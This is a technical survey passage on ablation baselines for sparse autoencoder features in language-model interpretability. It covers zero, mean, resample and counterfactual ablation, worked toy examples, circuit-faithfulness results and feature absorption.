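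This conclusion seems too strong for Llama 3.1 8B. A stable rank at the edited layer shows only that the rest of the vector still points towards the word, because the later layers have not yet run. The model's final output did change, with a median logit drop of 0.37, about 150 times the median for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B. Logit scales differ between models, but a feature with this much effect on the output is not redundant in the usual sense. The conclusion fits DeepSeek-R1 8B better, where the Llama Scope features had a median drop of only 0.003.

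### Why a null result is weak evidence

If zeroing a feature has a large effect, the model was using that part of the activation vector on that input. Zeroing can have no effect even when the model always uses the feature, because the rest of the model's state can be enough without it.

Suppose again that two features each encode the subject's number, with activations a and b, and that the metric is 4 × min(1, a + b). When both are 1, the metric is 4. Zeroing either one leaves it at 4, while zeroing both lowers it to 0. Gradient estimates also miss the effect, because the slope with respect to each feature is zero at the starting point and stays zero as that feature goes from 1 to 0, so averaging over intermediate values doesn't help. Only joint ablation reveals the effect, and with 50 active features at a token there are already 1,225 pairs to try.

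The second copy may also be in another layer. The residual stream carries information forward, so SAEs trained on different layers can use capacity on the same information, as Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) note in *ReSAE*. Zeroing a feature at layer 10 also doesn't affect information that earlier attention heads have already copied to another token. Some of the information may be in the SAE's error term. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* suggests that the errors contain features in an intermediate form, because restoring a small group of features in later layers completely repaired a circuit that had lost its residual-stream errors. Some parts of a model also start to contribute only after the regular ones are removed, as Wang and colleagues found with GPT-2's backup heads.

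The choice of metric can also produce a null result. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, ablating a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 suppresses the model's production of French but leaves its comprehension intact. A test of comprehension alone would have shown no effect.

Small samples are a simpler problem. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a test that accumulates evidence from paired ablations and lets researchers stop at any sample size without inflating the rate of false positives, which are features wrongly declared necessary. More prompts won't help the test detect a redundant feature if the true effect of zeroing that feature alone is zero.

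### Does the result depend on the dictionary?

Zeroing a feature removes whatever a particular SAE has assigned to it, and two SAEs can divide the same activation vector differently. Cho and colleagues compared two families of SAEs, Gemma Scope and BatchTopK, on the same Gemma models. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, both have a feature for "al", as in "et al." Zeroing it lowers the logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

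The effect of zeroing a feature can also depend on how many features the SAE may use per token. Cho and colleagues tested SAEs of equal width at layer 1 that keep a fixed number of features active. Zeroing a single-word feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.152 with 25 active features and 0.036 with 100, probably because each feature has to account for more of the vector when fewer are active. SAEs with JumpReLU thresholds showed no such trend.

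Ablating matched features can have different effects even in two SAEs with the same design and training data. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained five SAEs from different random starting points in each of three settings. Li paired each sampled feature with a partner in each of the other SAEs, using the one-to-one matching that best aligns the directions overall, and ablated the two separately. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two resulting changes in the model's output was at most 25% of the squared size of the change from ablating the sampled feature.

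In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the partners or used SAEs with random directions, so the matches are not due to chance. But in the first setting, most ablations had no close equivalent in another SAE. In case the second SAE splits one feature into several, Li also tried replacing the partner with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features. This raised the number of passes in that setting only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560.

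The disagreement usually arises at the edited layer itself. The two ablations subtract f v and f′v′. Summed over many tokens, the squared difference between these edits, relative to the squared size of the first, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the strengths are equal, c is 0.96 and ρ is 0.9, the difference is 0.27, which is above the 25% limit even though the directions are almost the same. Applying that limit to this formula correctly predicted the outcome at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

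Li studied the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. The SAEs were also small, and the setting with the lowest percentage averaged 552 active features out of 6,144, which is far denser than in typical language-model SAEs. Still, the results are a reason to repeat an ablation with a second SAE before attributing the effect to the model. Repeating it matters more for a claim that one particular feature is part of how the model works than for SHIFT, which only requires a set of features that removes the unwanted signal.

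## What does setting a feature to its mean measure, and whose mean?

As with an attention head, mean ablation sets a feature to its mean over the reference set, μ, removing its deviation from μ on each input. It therefore measures how much the behaviour depends on the feature's variation across that set. A feature that has the same value on every input in the set, like the verb feature in the earlier example, appears irrelevant even if the model can't do the task without it.

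### Three reference sets

Researchers usually average over ordinary text, over the task's prompts with all token positions pooled, or over the task's prompts with a separate mean for each position. These means differ for five-token agreement prompts like "The secretary near the car", where each noun is plural in half of the prompts. The plural feature from before has an activation of 10 on plural nouns, and the verb feature has one of 10 at the last token. Both are 0 elsewhere in these prompts, and each fires on 1% of tokens in ordinary text.

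Suppose also that log P("is") − log P("are") equals 4 − 0.8p, where p is the plural feature's activation at the subject. In the full model, the correct verb's log probability is then 4 higher than the other verb's on every prompt. The last column shows log P("is") − log P("are") for the empty circuit.

| Mean over | Plural feature at the subject | Plural feature at "near" | Verb feature at the last token | Empty circuit |
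|---|---|---|---|---|
| (actual activations) | 0 or 10 | 0 | 10 | |
| Ordinary text | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.92 |
| Task prompts, pooled | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Task prompts, by position | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Only the position-specific means preserve the template. They remove the subject's number but change nothing at "near" or in the verb feature. The pooled means turn the plural feature on at "near", where it never fires, and cut the verb feature to a fifth of its strength. The ordinary-text means remove almost everything, much as zero ablation would. The empty circuit then strongly favours "is", because this imaginary model represents a singular subject only by the absence of the plural feature.

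These differences matter most when the test set is one-sided. Suppose every test prompt has a singular subject and a circuit scores m(C) = 3.5 under all three baselines. Its faithfulness is 3.5/4 = 0.88 with position-specific means, 1.1/1.6 = 0.69 with pooled means and −0.42/0.08 = −5.25 with ordinary-text means.

A balanced test set removes the problem from the zero point, m(∅). With every part fixed at a constant, the empty circuit gives the same output on every prompt. Its preference for "is" therefore raises the score on singular prompts by exactly the amount it lowers it on plural ones, so m(∅) averages 0 for all three reference sets. The choice of reference set still affects m(C), and published circuits' scores can be sensitive to it. The reference set should also be balanced. If 80% of its subjects were singular, the position-specific mean at the subject would be 2 instead of 5, and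 the empty circuit would again favour "is" by 2.4.

The metric doesn't capture everything that ordinary-text means remove. If the verb feature raises the probabilities of "is" and "are" by the same factor, switching it off leaves m unchanged, even if "and" or a full stop becomes the most likely next token. Marks and colleagues describe the empty circuit as the model's "prior" performance, given information about the task but not about the specific input. Position-specific means fit that description, but ordinary-text means also remove the information about the task.

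Position-specific means only make sense when the prompts share a template. In unaligned text, the fifth token may be a noun in one passage and a comma in the next, so a mean for position 5 preserves little besides information about position.

### Features that are constant across the task

The main argument for task means is that they keep circuits small. Suppose the task is to predict the output of short Python programs. A feature for "this is Python" fires on every prompt, and the model may well need it. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to include that feature and every other feature the task requires, even those needed for any text. Under mean ablation over the task's prompts, the feature keeps its usual activation whether or not it belongs to the circuit. The circuit then needs only the features whose activations vary between programs, such as those that track whether a dictionary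 contains the requested key. Circuit work on Gemma 2 9B has used task means for this reason.

This saving changes what a high score means. If a circuit of 20 features has a faithfulness of 1, those 20 are enough only while the ablated features still supply everything the prompts have in common. The circuit would not show a researcher how the model recognises Python. Adding JavaScript programs to the reference set would make the Python feature vary, and the circuit might then have to include it. The reference set therefore partly determines which behaviour the circuit explains.

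### The agreement circuits of 2024

Marks and colleagues' agreement circuits are the best-known use of mean ablation on SAE features. The first version of the work, from March 2024, studied Pythia-70M, which has six layers. It used four kinds of prompt:

- a plain subject, as in "The parents"
- a subject inside a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers"
- a subject before a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like"
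- a subject before a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars"

Marks and colleagues scored features and error terms by the estimated effect of copying their values from the paired prompt, and kept those above a threshold. To test the resulting circuit on held-out pairs, they used a different baseline, setting everything outside the circuit to its position-specific mean. They began the test at layer 2 because the early layers mostly process particular words, and the held-out prompts contain different words. The test scores are therefore little evidence of whether the early part of a circuit is right.

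The earlier comparison of fewer than 100 features with about 1,500 neurons comes from this test, though the 100 are nodes, each of which is a feature or an error term at one token position. Ablating a few nodes of the feature circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the error terms left in place. Doing the same with neurons meant ablating hundreds. The final 2025 version adds Gemma 2 2B, where Marks and colleagues needed about 500 nodes to account for most of the performance, and about 50,000 neurons to account for half.

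The node counts make the feature circuits look somewhat smaller than they are, because each error term counts as one node although it is an entire vector. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand are also much less faithful than those behind the headline numbers. To keep the number of nodes manageable, they chose an 86-node circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, with a faithfulness of 0.21. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, while others detect the boundaries of the clause and help carry that information to the end of the clause.

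The comparison with neurons is out of date because it did not use the activations inside the MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues used these activations on the same benchmark in Llama 3.1 8B, also with mean ablation, and needed only about 200 neurons for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Part of the improvement came from a better search method, RelP, which estimates each neuron's effect in one backward pass by treating the network's nonlinear steps as linear. *RelP* (2025) reruns the Pythia-70M experiment and reports that the method also finds more faithful neuron circuits there, as well as more faithful feature circuits when the attention and MLP error terms are left out.

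*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports an even sparser circuit in Pythia-1B. It contains about one in 6,000 of the MLP neurons under study but is nearly as necessary and sufficient for agreement as the whole set. The circuit carries the subject's number to the prediction position through one attention head in layer 13. The study excludes the first MLP block at the subject position because ablating it is "globally destructive". Like the tested part of Marks and colleagues' circuits, this circuit may therefore explain how the model moves the subject's number but not how it determines that number.

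### Averaging thousands of features at once

Mean-ablating one rare feature adds a tiny amount of its direction to tokens where it is inactive. A circuit test does this to nearly every feature in the dictionary at once. Li and Subramani use a dictionary of 16,384 features at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Suppose 100 features in a dictionary of that size are active at each token, each with an activation of 10. If all features are active equally often over ordinary text, each is active on 100/16,384, or 0.61%, of tokens and has a mean activation of 0.061. Mean-ablating the whole dictionary then replaces 100 activations of 10 with 16,384 activations of 0.061 at each token.

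The total activation is 1,000 in both states, but the length of the resulting vector depends on the angles between the directions. For N features with equal activation μ and an average cosine of c between pairs of directions,

length² = μ² [N + N(N − 1)c]

| | 100 features at 10 | 16,384 features at 0.061 |
|---|---|---|
| Length if the directions are orthogonal | 100 | 7.8 |
| Length if the average cosine is 0.01 | 141 | 100 |

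If the directions are orthogonal, the sum of the means is only 8% as long as the normal vector. An average cosine of 0.01 between directions makes the sum 13 times as long, because the small contributions from 134 million pairs add up.

In the second case, the ablated vector has a fairly normal length but almost no content. Before ablation, the vector's component is about 20 along an active feature's direction and averages about 10 along a silent feature's direction, all of it from overlap with active features. After mean ablation, the component is about 10 along every feature's direction, so no feature stands out.

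The estimate assumes that all features fire equally often and equally strongly, but in real SAEs a few dense features supply a large share of the total activation. The 16,384 directions also can't all be orthogonal in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. The estimate is very sensitive to the average cosine, which is a guess.

Fortunately, there is no need to guess. Averaging the SAE's decomposition over the reference set gives

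Σᵢ μᵢvᵢ + b = average reconstruction

so a researcher can measure the summed means directly by subtracting b from the average reconstruction. If training has made b close to the average activation vector, the summed means nearly cancel, however many features are slightly on. If the researcher mean-ablates the error term as well, the result is exactly the average activation vector, the same vector that mean ablation without any SAE would produce. The dictionary makes a difference only when some of its features keep their own values.

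Setting all features to their means leaves the whole dictionary slightly active mainly when the means are taken over ordinary text. With position-specific task means, a feature that never fires at a given position has a mean of exactly 0 there, so most of the dictionary stays off. The unusual values are concentrated in the features that fire on some prompts and not others.

The vector's length matters because transformers rescale the residual stream before each block and before the final output, which amplifies whatever remains in a short vector. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, found this effect under zero ablation. Removing most of a small model shortened the final vector, and the last rescaling step amplified the circuit's small contribution towards the right answer. When the author froze the scaling factors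 at their values from the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

### The objections from causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) argue against mean ablation in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*. Their method tests an explanation of a model by replacing everything the explanation treats as irrelevant with values from randomly drawn inputs. They think this resampling tests the claim that a component doesn't matter better than zero or mean ablation does.

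One objection to using the mean is that it may be unlike any output the component produces. In the agreement example, the plural feature is 0 or 10 at the subject, and its mean is 5. Training did not determine how the later layers should respond to 5. The table above assumed a linear response, which makes 5 neutral. If the later layers instead treat anything above 3 as plural, the "uninformed" model will predict "are" with high confidence on every prompt.

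Mean ablation can distort measured performance in either direction. Chan and colleagues imagine a regression model whose output rises when an irrelevant module is fixed at its mean. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and the output rises by 1. If the model originally predicts 12, mean ablation increases the error from 2 to 3, so the module looks useful. If it predicts 8, the error falls from 2 to 1, so the module looks harmful.

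Their remaining objection is that a constant can't give the model misleading information. They describe a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The model normally computes its answer from modules M1 and M2, but if M2 is off, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's mean output is 0, mean ablation has the same effect as dropout, so M3 takes over and M2 appears irrelevant. Resampling would replace M2's output with its output on a different input, and performance would drop.

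This objection is stronger for SAE features that fire on a large share of the task's prompts than for those that rarely fire. A feature that rarely fires has a mean close to 0, so mean ablation resembles an ordinary input on which the concept is absent, and the model may use other evidence instead. Most values resampled from ordinary text are also 0 for such a feature, so resampling often fails to mislead the model too. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports that resampling can also fail to reject a false explanation when effects cancel out.

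### Why the weight-sparse circuits use mean ablation anyway

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, using individual neurons and channels instead of SAE features. They held everything outside the circuit at its mean over the pretraining data. A mean over the task's data could instead give the circuit task-specific features that it didn't have to compute.

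Gao and colleagues concede that mean ablation is a strictly weaker test than requiring the model to work with any value from the pretraining distribution. In early experiments, the stronger requirement was much harder to meet. But they think mean ablation loses little. They argue that unusual values outside the circuit matter only if the circuit depends on those parts of the model. Even then, they should hurt performance far more often than help it, so the method would tend to make circuits look worse than they are.

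This argument works for a circuit chosen in advance, but a search can find the rare cases where unusual values help. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* provides evidence of this by replacing the target words in a pronoun task, so that sentences about men had to end in "is" and sentences about women in "when". The original model had no reason to do this task, but the search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

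The author used zero ablation in that search because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. The author now suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful, though it would have required about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter on the post reports that mean ablation generally gave them smaller circuits. Another argues that mean ablation is also vulnerable, because a search over a large graph can pick parts whose removal effects cancel out in just the right way. Circuits chosen by a threshold on estimated effects, like those of Marks and colleagues, should be less vulnerable because they aren't directly optimised for the score.

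To deal with models that depend on variation, Gao and colleagues also ablate the circuit itself and confirm that performance collapses. They say this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and the example with three modules shows why. Suppose a search wrongly returns M1 and M3 and leaves out M2. This circuit still passes both tests. It performs well because M3 takes over when M2 is at its mean, and ablating M1 and M3 ruins performance because the model needs M1 in any case.

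Gao and colleagues' strongest argument for mean ablation is that it gives more complete circuits than copying values from a paired prompt. In one of their tasks, a program sets a variable to either an empty set or an empty string, and the model has to predict whether ".add" or "+=" follows the variable's next appearance. The variable's name differs between pairs but is the same within each pair. Copying values within a pair therefore doesn't disturb the parts of the model that handle the name, so the circuit can omit the step that copies the name to the final token. A mean over many programs doesn't preserve any one name, so the circuit has to include that step. Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores with paired values, but found the resulting circuits unsatisfying as explanations.

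The agreement prompts have the same structure. Each pair, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", shares a noun, and different pairs use different nouns. Copying feature values from the other prompt in the pair preserves the information about which noun it is, while mean ablation over all the prompts removes most of it.

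## What does copying a feature's value from a counterfactual input measure?

Researchers use counterfactual patching to find out which features carry the difference between two particular inputs. They run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The teacher", and overwrite one feature with the activation it has on the counterfactual prompt, "The teachers". The resulting change in the metric is the feature's indirect effect. In the form that Marks and colleagues use,

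indirect effect = m(clean prompt, with f set to its counterfactual value) − m(clean prompt)

With m = log P("is") − log P("are"), a negative indirect effect means that the copied value pushes the model towards "are".

### Silent or active on each prompt

A feature can be inactive or active on each of the two prompts, which gives four cases. The table shows an example of each from an imaginary model in which the metric is m = 3.5 + 0.5s − 0.4p − 0.5q. Here s, p and q are the activations of a singular feature, a plural feature and an occupation feature that is slightly stronger on plural nouns. The metric is 4 on "The teacher" and −4 on "The teachers".

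| Feature | "The teacher" | "The teachers" | Effect of copying | Effect of zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Singular (s) | 6 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Plural (p) | 0 | 10 | −4 | 0 |
| Occupation (q) | 5 | 7 | −1 | +2.5 |

Most features in the dictionary, like the Python feature, are inactive on both prompts, so copying their values changes nothing. The singular feature has a value of 0 on the counterfactual prompt, so copying that value is the same as zeroing the feature.

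The plural feature is already inactive on "The teacher", so zeroing it there has no effect. Copying its value from "The teachers" has the largest effect, because the model's output on "The teacher" depends on this feature being inactive. A researcher who zeroes features could still find this one by also using "The teachers" as a clean prompt, so zeroing misses it only when all the test prompts have singular subjects.

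For the occupation feature, the two baselines give effects with opposite signs. Copying raises its value from 5 to 7, while zeroing lowers it from 5 to 0. If the feature were 5 on both prompts, copying would have no effect, however much the model relied on it. Any feature with equal values on both prompts also scores zero in estimates like Li and Subramani's, which multiply the difference between the two activations by a gradient.

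In this example, the effects of copying each feature's value add up to −8, the whole difference between the prompts. In a real model they usually won't, because features interact and the error term accounts for part of the difference.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, prefer copied values because real inputs produce them. Each value is realistic on its own, but the combination may not be, since copying in the plural feature's value leaves the singular feature at 6.

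### How the pair determines the answer

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Copying them from an Italian translation locates the parts that represent the language. Neither comparison locates the parts that both of its prompts need. Likewise, copying between a sentence about the country Angela Merkel leads and the same sentence about Joe Biden won't locate the parts that represent political leaders in general.

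Even "The teacher" and "The teachers" differ in more than number. The plural also ends in "s", so a feature that detects words ending in "s" would change too, and it would be included in the circuit if it had any influence on the verb. Adding pairs such as "The man" and "The men" would help separate features that detect number from features that detect a final "s".

Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. In the sentences about Mary and John, for example, replacing a name with a random one turns the task into choosing the right name over a random name. Everyone who uses their benchmark gets the same pairs of original and counterfactual inputs.

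The two inputs can also have the same meaning. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that sometimes change their answer to a yes-or-no question about a medical image when someone rewords it. In one case, the margin in favour of "yes" was −0.625 on the reworded question. Giving a single SAE feature its value from the original question raised the margin to 2.0 and flipped the answer. Ten randomly chosen features had much less effect, but their values were nearly the same for both wordings, so copying them barely changed the model's activations. Features whose values differed as much as the selected feature's would have been a fairer comparison.

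Copying also requires a rule for matching token positions between the two inputs. "Teacher" and "teachers" are easy to match if each is a single token, but models split words differently, so *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) checks for each model whether a pair is suitable for single-token patching. When prompts have different lengths, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) matches positions within the model's response. Mueller and colleagues choose some positions by their role, such as the letter of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

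Some behaviours may have no suitable pair of inputs. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that studies have mostly used toy tasks for which pairs are easy to write, and that each new task takes human ingenuity. Preference data, which records the better and worse of two responses, provides ready-made pairs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, uses such pairs and offers zero ablation for cases without one. But two free-form responses can differ in many ways, so these pairs isolate a single difference much less well than "The teacher" and "The teachers" do.

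### Patching in both directions

A researcher can also run the model on "The teachers" and copy in a feature's value from "The teacher", to see whether the preference for "is" comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda call this "denoising", and it tests whether the clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. They use "noising" for copying counterfactual values into the clean run, which tests whether the clean value is necessary for the behaviour.

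If the effects of features add up, the two directions give effects of the same size with opposite signs. When features interact, the sizes can differ. Suppose features a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. The table shows how much copying a alone changes m.

| How m depends on a and b | Noising a | Denoising a |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: 4 × min(1, a + b) | 0 | +4 |
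| Both are required: 4ab | −4 | 0 |
| Effects add: 2a + 2b | −2 | +2 |

Denoising can therefore find redundant features one at a time, whereas zeroing would have to remove them together. It misses features that only work together, but noising finds these. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, for circuits built from AND, OR and additive connections. Most circuit searches use only noising, so they tend to leave out redundant parts. Chen and colleagues recommend combining both directions. By their analysis, gradient estimates do even worse, because they miss every branch of an OR connection under noising and every branch of an AND connection under denoising.

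Some evidence suggests redundancy among SAE features. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that features for hypernymy, the relation between a broader term and a narrower one, were often sufficient to produce a classification but much less often necessary. Features for the reverse relation were more consistently both sufficient and necessary. The paper attributes the difference to hypernymy being spread over many features. These results are based on the predictions of a probe, a separate classifier that reads the model's activations, so they may not apply to the model's own output.

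True backups are harder to find. Heimersheim and Nanda treat them as a case where either part is enough, but this fits only if the backup is already active on the clean prompt. A backup feature that stays inactive until the main feature fails could have a value of 0 on both prompts, and then copying its value between them changes nothing. To find it, the researcher would have to disable the main feature and see what becomes active. The backup also makes the main feature look less important under noising. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of attention heads in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so only about 30% of the loss was visible.

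Denoising can also overstate the importance of late features. A feature's clean value in a late layer already reflects what earlier layers computed from the clean prompt. Restoring it may bring back the correct verb without showing where the model detected the subject's number.

The words "necessary" and "sufficient" are also harder to apply to sparse features than to attention heads. Noising the plural feature on "The teacher" adds a signal instead of removing one, so a large effect means that the feature's inactivity is necessary for the model to prefer "is".

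### Drawing the value at random

Resample ablation copies the value from a random input instead of a chosen partner. If the reference set contains equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, half the draws leave the plural feature unchanged, and the average effect is half that of a paired copy. Li and Janson classify counterfactual patching as only a partial ablation because a value from a paired input can carry information specific to the clean prompt, while a value from an unrelated random input can't.

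When the reference set is ordinary text, rare features make the estimate very noisy. Suppose the plural feature is 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and that inserting the value 10 at "teacher" lowers m by 4, as in the earlier example. A random draw then lowers m by 4 with probability 1% and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average effect is −0.04, but the standard deviation of a single draw is 4 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.40, about ten times as large.

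| Number of draws | Chance that no draw activates the feature |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

With ten draws, a researcher would most likely see no effect, and a single active draw would give an estimate of −0.4, ten times too large. For a standard error equal to a fraction r of the average effect,

draws needed = (1 − p) / (p r²)

where p is the firing rate. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this is 9,900 draws for one feature at one token. A paired copy from "The teachers" activates the feature every time and measures the full effect of −4 in a single patched run.

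The noise is much smaller where the feature is already active, because nearly every draw there has the same effect as zeroing.

### Swapping facts about cities

The main tests of copied SAE features use RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, who call the operation an interchange intervention. The model reads a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher replaces the values of a set of features at the city's name with their values from a sentence about Tokyo. If the features represent the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. The same swap should not change the answer to a question about the language people speak in Paris. The score is the average of the two success rates.

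In Llama 2 7B, copying SAE feature values scored 48.6% on entities held out from training. Copying the entire activation vector scored 40.5%, and copying a learned selection of neurons (here, single entries of the vector) scored 52.2%. A version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions by training on such copying, scored highest, at 60.1%.

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) used a simpler version with 40 cities and 3,200 swaps. Half the swaps were meant to change only the country and half only the continent. Chaudhary and Geiger trained a mask to select which features to copy. On the country swaps at layer 1, the best of four SAEs scored 73%, neurons scored 71% and DAS scored 94%. The other three SAEs scored between 43% and 59%.

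The best SAE did not really separate the two facts. When the aim was to change the country, the model gave the right country 95% of the time but the right continent only 51% of the time. When the aim was to change the continent, it gave the right country 97% of the time and the right continent 49% of the time. This is roughly what we would expect if the mask copied both facts in the first case and neither in the second.

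SAE reconstruction error may explain some of the low scores. Huang and colleagues rebuild the activation vector from the features alone, so this error can lower an SAE's score. In Chaudhary and Geiger's experiment, one SAE's reconstruction removed about half of GPT-2's knowledge of the cities before any swap. Adding the error term back would prevent this damage, but it would also leave some information about the original city in place. The best SAE's reconstruction preserved 95% of the knowledge, so reconstruction error is unlikely to explain that SAE's failure to separate country from continent.

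Newer SAEs give broadly similar results. Mueller and colleagues tested Gemma Scope features on RAVEL in Gemma 2 2B, again with a learned mask. The table shows accuracy averaged over layers.

| Fact to change | SAE features | Neurons | DAS | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 64% | 66% | 75% | 48% |
| Country | 49% | 53% | 57% | 49% |
| Language | 53% | 54% | 62% | 45% |

Results also depend on the type of SAE. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared seven types in *SAEBench* and found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality, did best on RAVEL. They also caution that a swap can succeed by changing a few influential features even when the concept is spread over many. Zeroing is a stricter test of whether a researcher has found all the features for a concept, because any feature that isn't zeroed can still supply the concept.

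Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, measured how many features had to be edited for a change to succeed. They ran GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John, and used an algorithm to remove features active on the original prompt and add features active on the counterfactual one. A dictionary they built from labelled prompts needed only one removal and one addition. SAEs trained on the task's prompts could change the order of the names with two to six edits, but SAEs trained on ordinary text often needed 32 or more.

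The ordinary-text SAEs did no better than task-trained SAEs with fixed random directions. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, but *SAGE* (2024) later found that even 16 edits failed for some properties of the same sentences.

### Success through an unused path

A copied value can also change the output through a path that the model doesn't use on either prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, constructs an example. In a simple version, the activation vector has two entries. The first is 0 on "The teacher" and 1 on "The teachers", but it doesn't affect later layers. The second affects the verb but is 0 on both prompts.

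Another direction points equally along both entries. The vector's component along it is 0 on "The teacher" and 1/√2 on "The teachers", because of the first entry. Copying that component into the run on "The teacher" changes the vector from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The preferred verb may change because the second entry is now 0.5, even though that entry is normally 0 on both prompts.

SAE features should be less prone to this than DAS directions, because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, while DAS learns whatever direction produces the desired answer. Some of DAS's lead on RAVEL could therefore come from paths the model doesn't normally use.

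## How does ablation create feature combinations the model never produces?

Copying the plural feature's value into the run on "The teacher" sets the plural feature to 10 but leaves the singular feature at 6. Each value is ordinary, but no noun produces both together. The resulting state is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike the states the model reaches on ordinary inputs.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that such mixtures are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural values of two coordinates fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of a state at the disc's right edge with the second coordinate of a state at its top edge gives a state r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The proof extends to every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, because only in such a box can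 any natural value of one coordinate occur with any natural value of the other.

Strictly speaking, almost every edit is off-distribution. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) note that prompts are countable, so natural states are separate points in a continuous space. They prove that adding a fixed steering vector almost surely produces a state that no prompt can produce. Similar reasoning should apply to most ablations. Because nearly every edit fails this standard, it can't help a researcher choose a baseline. A more useful test is whether the later layers process the edited state as they would a natural one.

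### Features that exclude each other

If half the subjects in the reference set are plural, the position-specific means of the singular and plural features are 3 and 5. The table shows how different edits change the run on "The teacher".

| Edit | Singular feature | Plural feature | Natural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Zero both | 0 | 0 | No |
| Set both to their means | 3 | 5 | No |
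| Copy only the plural feature from "The teachers" | 6 | 10 | No |
| Copy both from "The teachers" | 0 | 10 | Yes |

Zero ablation can't turn on two mutually exclusive features, such as singular and plural, but it can leave a noun with neither. Resampling avoids the problem if both values come from the same input. If the researcher draws them separately and each feature is active on half of the inputs, a quarter of the draws turn both features on and another quarter turn both off.

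In a circuit test, the best baseline depends on which features the circuit contains. Suppose the prompt is "The teachers" and the circuit contains the plural feature but not the singular one, so the test ablates the singular feature. Zero ablation leaves the singular feature at 0 and the plural feature at 10, which is a natural combination. Mean ablation raises the singular feature to 3, and copying its value from "The teacher" raises it to 6. Counterfactual patching therefore produces the least natural combination here, although copying every feature would produce a natural one.

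### General and specific features

Some features normally occur together. A model might represent the word "short" with one feature for the word and another for "starts with S". Zeroing only the "starts with S" feature would leave the model representing "short" without the information that it starts with S. Zeroing only the word feature would leave a less unusual combination, because many other words start with S.

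SAEs complicate this through feature absorption, described in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024). If "short" always implies "starts with S", the SAE can add the S direction to the "short" feature and leave the "starts with S" feature off. This gives the same reconstruction with one active feature instead of two, which lowers the training penalty on activations. In the paper's toy model with four known features, an SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one could fire only alongside another.

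Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. At layer 3, one feature fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's direction is about a fifth as well aligned with the S direction as the general feature's, but its activation is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Zeroing it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they removed the S direction from the feature before zeroing it, the effect disappeared. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

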